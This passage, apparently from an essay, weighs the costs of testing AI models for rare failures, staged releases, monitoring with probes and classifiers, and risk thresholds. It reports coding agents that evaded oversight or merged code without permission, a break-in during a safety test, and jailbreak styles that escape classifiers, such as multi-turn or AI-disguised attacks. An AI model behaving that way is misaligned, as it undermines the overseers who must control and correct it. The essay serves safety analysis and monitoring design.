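The break-even formulas assume that the failure exists. If the failure in the one-in-10-million example exists, each test has a one-in-10-million chance of preventing $1 million of harm, so it is worth 10 cents. A test costs 1.25 cents, so searching for this failure alone is worthwhile only if the chance that it exists is above one in eight. A developer who starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the failure exists should stop after about 19 million clean tests, which cost about $240,000, because by then the chance has fallen to one in eight.

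Finding a failure also saves nothing unless the fix works. IT Brief UK reports that after OpenAI rewrote an instruction that had encouraged one kind of misbehaviour in its internal coding agents, similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. A fix that removes half the failures halves the value of finding them, which raises the first threshold by a factor of 1.4.

Harm to outsiders, who have no say in the testing budget, makes a larger difference. A developer that bears only 1% of the harm its model causes will act as though H were 100 times smaller. It will then stop searching at failures ten times as common as it should. Its threshold for choosing between testing and waiting for users to notice failures will be off by a factor of 100, because that threshold depends on H rather than on the square root of H.

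Tests can harm outsiders too. Hugging Face was neither OpenAI's customer nor a participant in the safety test that led to the break-in mentioned earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities, so for more capable models, c should include the expected damage from the test itself. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. Keeping those safeguards on during a test would make it safer but would reveal less about what the model does without them.

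The remaining cost is delay. If each day of delay costs a developer $1 million in lost sales, holding a release for a week to look for the one-in-10-million failure costs $7 million, far more than the tests or the harm. Competition raises the cost of delay. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative with a model it said surpassed Anthropic's best.

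Delaying a release can also harm the public. RAND argued that if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, then with each extra month of testing, more people die in crashes that the cars would have prevented. The argument is weaker for a new chatbot, because people can usually keep using the previous one. It is stronger when the new model makes fewer dangerous mistakes than the old one.

### Releasing to a few people first

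A staged release gives a model to a small group before everyone else. It still takes 1/d failures on average for someone to notice the problem, but far fewer happen during the repair. At 1% of ChatGPT's 2025 traffic, a one-in-10-million failure would happen about 18 times in a week instead of 1,750. If people notice one failure in ten, the stage would need to last 12 days for a 95% chance that somebody notices at least one.

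Real release stages can be too small or too short to catch rare failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 partners gave feedback before the model's release. If each had sent 1,000 messages a day for four weeks, a one-in-10-million failure would have had a 43% chance of occurring, and a lower chance of being noticed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying subscribers and outside developers due to get it "in the coming days".

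Semafor says the early access was meant to let businesses address their vulnerabilities, so finding rare failures wasn't its main purpose. OpenAI also planned to restrict Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a smaller group for longer. Limits like these reduce the harm a failure or an attacker can do, even if nobody notices a failure.

Small stages are more useful for catching common failures that no test covers. After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

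### Screening live traffic

A developer can notice more failures by having a judge read every conversation. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) says that using a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of running the service. Google DeepMind, where the researchers work, first uses a cheaper, small classifier called a probe. It reads the internal activity the model has already produced while processing the prompt, so it adds almost nothing to the cost. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. In tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, one such combination cost about a fiftieth as much as sending everything to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer errors, although the uncertainty was wide.

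The share of attacks that each classifier missed on its own depended heavily on how the attacker wrote the prompt.

| Type of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Hidden in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Short and direct | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Spread over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Disguised by another AI | 42.5% | 20.7% |

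For this one kind of misuse, d therefore ranges from about 57% to 98% with the probe alone. The probe also flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which would be 17.5 million prompts a day at ChatGPT's 2025 volume.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran it in the background on a month of real Claude traffic. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. It used about a fortieth as much compute as a system that applied a full classifier to every exchange, and 3.5% as much as the previous generation. If that generation added 23% to the cost of serving the model, as the original Constitutional Classifiers did, the new one adds about 0.8%. Over 10 billion one-cent responses, that is $800,000, more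 than twice the cost of finding a one-in-28-million failure before release. The cost grows with use, but the system also protects against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, provided that the classifiers detect them.

These systems block automatically because human reviewers couldn't keep up with the volume. Flagging 0.05% of 2.5 billion daily messages would produce 1.25 million flags, and reviewing them at $5 each would cost more than $6 million a day. Automatic blocking prevents the harm as well as revealing the attempt, but attackers can try again. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that a monitor on two 2025 models blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests, but the tests didn't account for people rewording a blocked request.

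Human review makes more sense for agents, which do fewer but longer tasks. OpenAI's monitor covers more than 99.9% of its employees' coding-agent traffic. Out of tens of millions of sessions, about 1,000 went to people for review, according to IT Brief UK. The monitor flagged every problem that employees had reported, but this is weak evidence that it catches hidden failures, because employees can report only what they notice.

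Monitoring can also be a waste of money when failures are rare. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a system that drafts replies to customers and makes an error in 2% of them. It assumes that a missed error costs $50 and a false alarm $0.42. Without a monitor, errors cost $1,000 per 1,000 queries, and the best monitor cuts the total to $8.96. If the error rate were one in a million, errors would cost only 5 cents per 1,000 queries. Even a detector that caught every error would then be worth using only if it raised fewer than one false alarm in about 8,400 queries.

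Developers depend on reports to learn of failures that no monitor detects. If one victim in ten notices a failure and one in ten of those reports it, the developer hears of it after about 100 failures. If easier reporting raised that to half of those who notice, the developer would hear after about 20. At $1,000 per failure, that would save $80,000 for each kind of failure found this way.

### Is finding a failure getting cheaper?

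Common failures are already cheap to find. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for biases that affect models' decisions but that the models don't mention in their reasoning. The search found 52 such biases across seven models, at about $97 each. Abandoning unpromising leads early cut the total cost from roughly $7,500 to $5,000. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously weakened oversight of their work in about 2% of them, for example by merging code without permission. At $5 a run, finding such a failure costs about $250, so the difficulty is fixing it.

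Whether rarer failures are worth searching for depends largely on the price of running the model. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that prices for economy models halve every 1.1 years. At that rate, prices would fall a hundredfold in about seven years, which would make it worth searching for failures ten times as rare. Epoch AI reports that the price of a fixed level of performance falls much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task.

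But a developer has to test the model it is about to release, and can't substitute a cheaper one that performs as well as last year's. Du finds almost no steady decline in the price of flagship models, partly because reasoning models cost about 31 times as much as others. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the hardest new tasks are expensive to run at first, and that the price of a given ability then falls quickly. Testing before release happens while the price is still high. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the total cost of running benchmarks has stayed flat or risen, even as the price of a given level of performance has dropped.

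Longer tasks make testing more expensive. Gartner (2026) estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. That increase alone would multiply the threshold by 2.2 to 5.5. But agents are becoming more efficient. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on one test of computer use, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Growing use makes testing more worthwhile. Ten times as many uses lower the threshold, the lowest failure rate worth searching for, by a factor of about three. Safer models have the opposite effect. OpenAI says Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor to take destructive actions in realistic work settings. When a failure rate halves, finding the failure costs twice as much and prevents half as much harm, so each dollar of testing prevents a quarter as much harm. If failures became ten times rarer, use would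 have to grow 100-fold for testing to be as good an investment as before.

### How rare is rare enough?

Other industries decide how much risk is tolerable rather than leaving the answer to a cost calculation. American guidance for airliners sorts failures by severity, and each step up the scale lowers the tolerable rate 100-fold. It allows a hazardous failure, which might kill a few people, less than once in 10 million flight hours. The next step up is the once-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures mentioned earlier. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. In the oil and gas industry, the engineer writing for MIRI puts the highest routinely accepted risk from a single source at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year. NASA accepts far more, a 1 in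 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission, but the astronauts know the risk and choose to take it.

AI developers set their thresholds mostly by what a model can do. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. Axios explains that this means it can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems. Reaching that level triggers stronger safeguards, but the level doesn't specify how often they may fail. The engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of the risk left after its precautions.

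Regulators haven't set a maximum failure rate either. Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers define for themselves which risks are acceptable. California's SB 53, passed the same year, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

The aviation figure would not be strict enough for a chatbot, which is used far more often. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, one catastrophe per billion messages would mean two or three a day. To have only a 10% chance of a catastrophe in a single year, roughly what the airliner standard allows over a large fleet's whole life, a chatbot would need a failure rate below about one in 9 trillion messages. Showing this by random testing would take 27 trillion tests without a failure, at a cost of about $340 billion.
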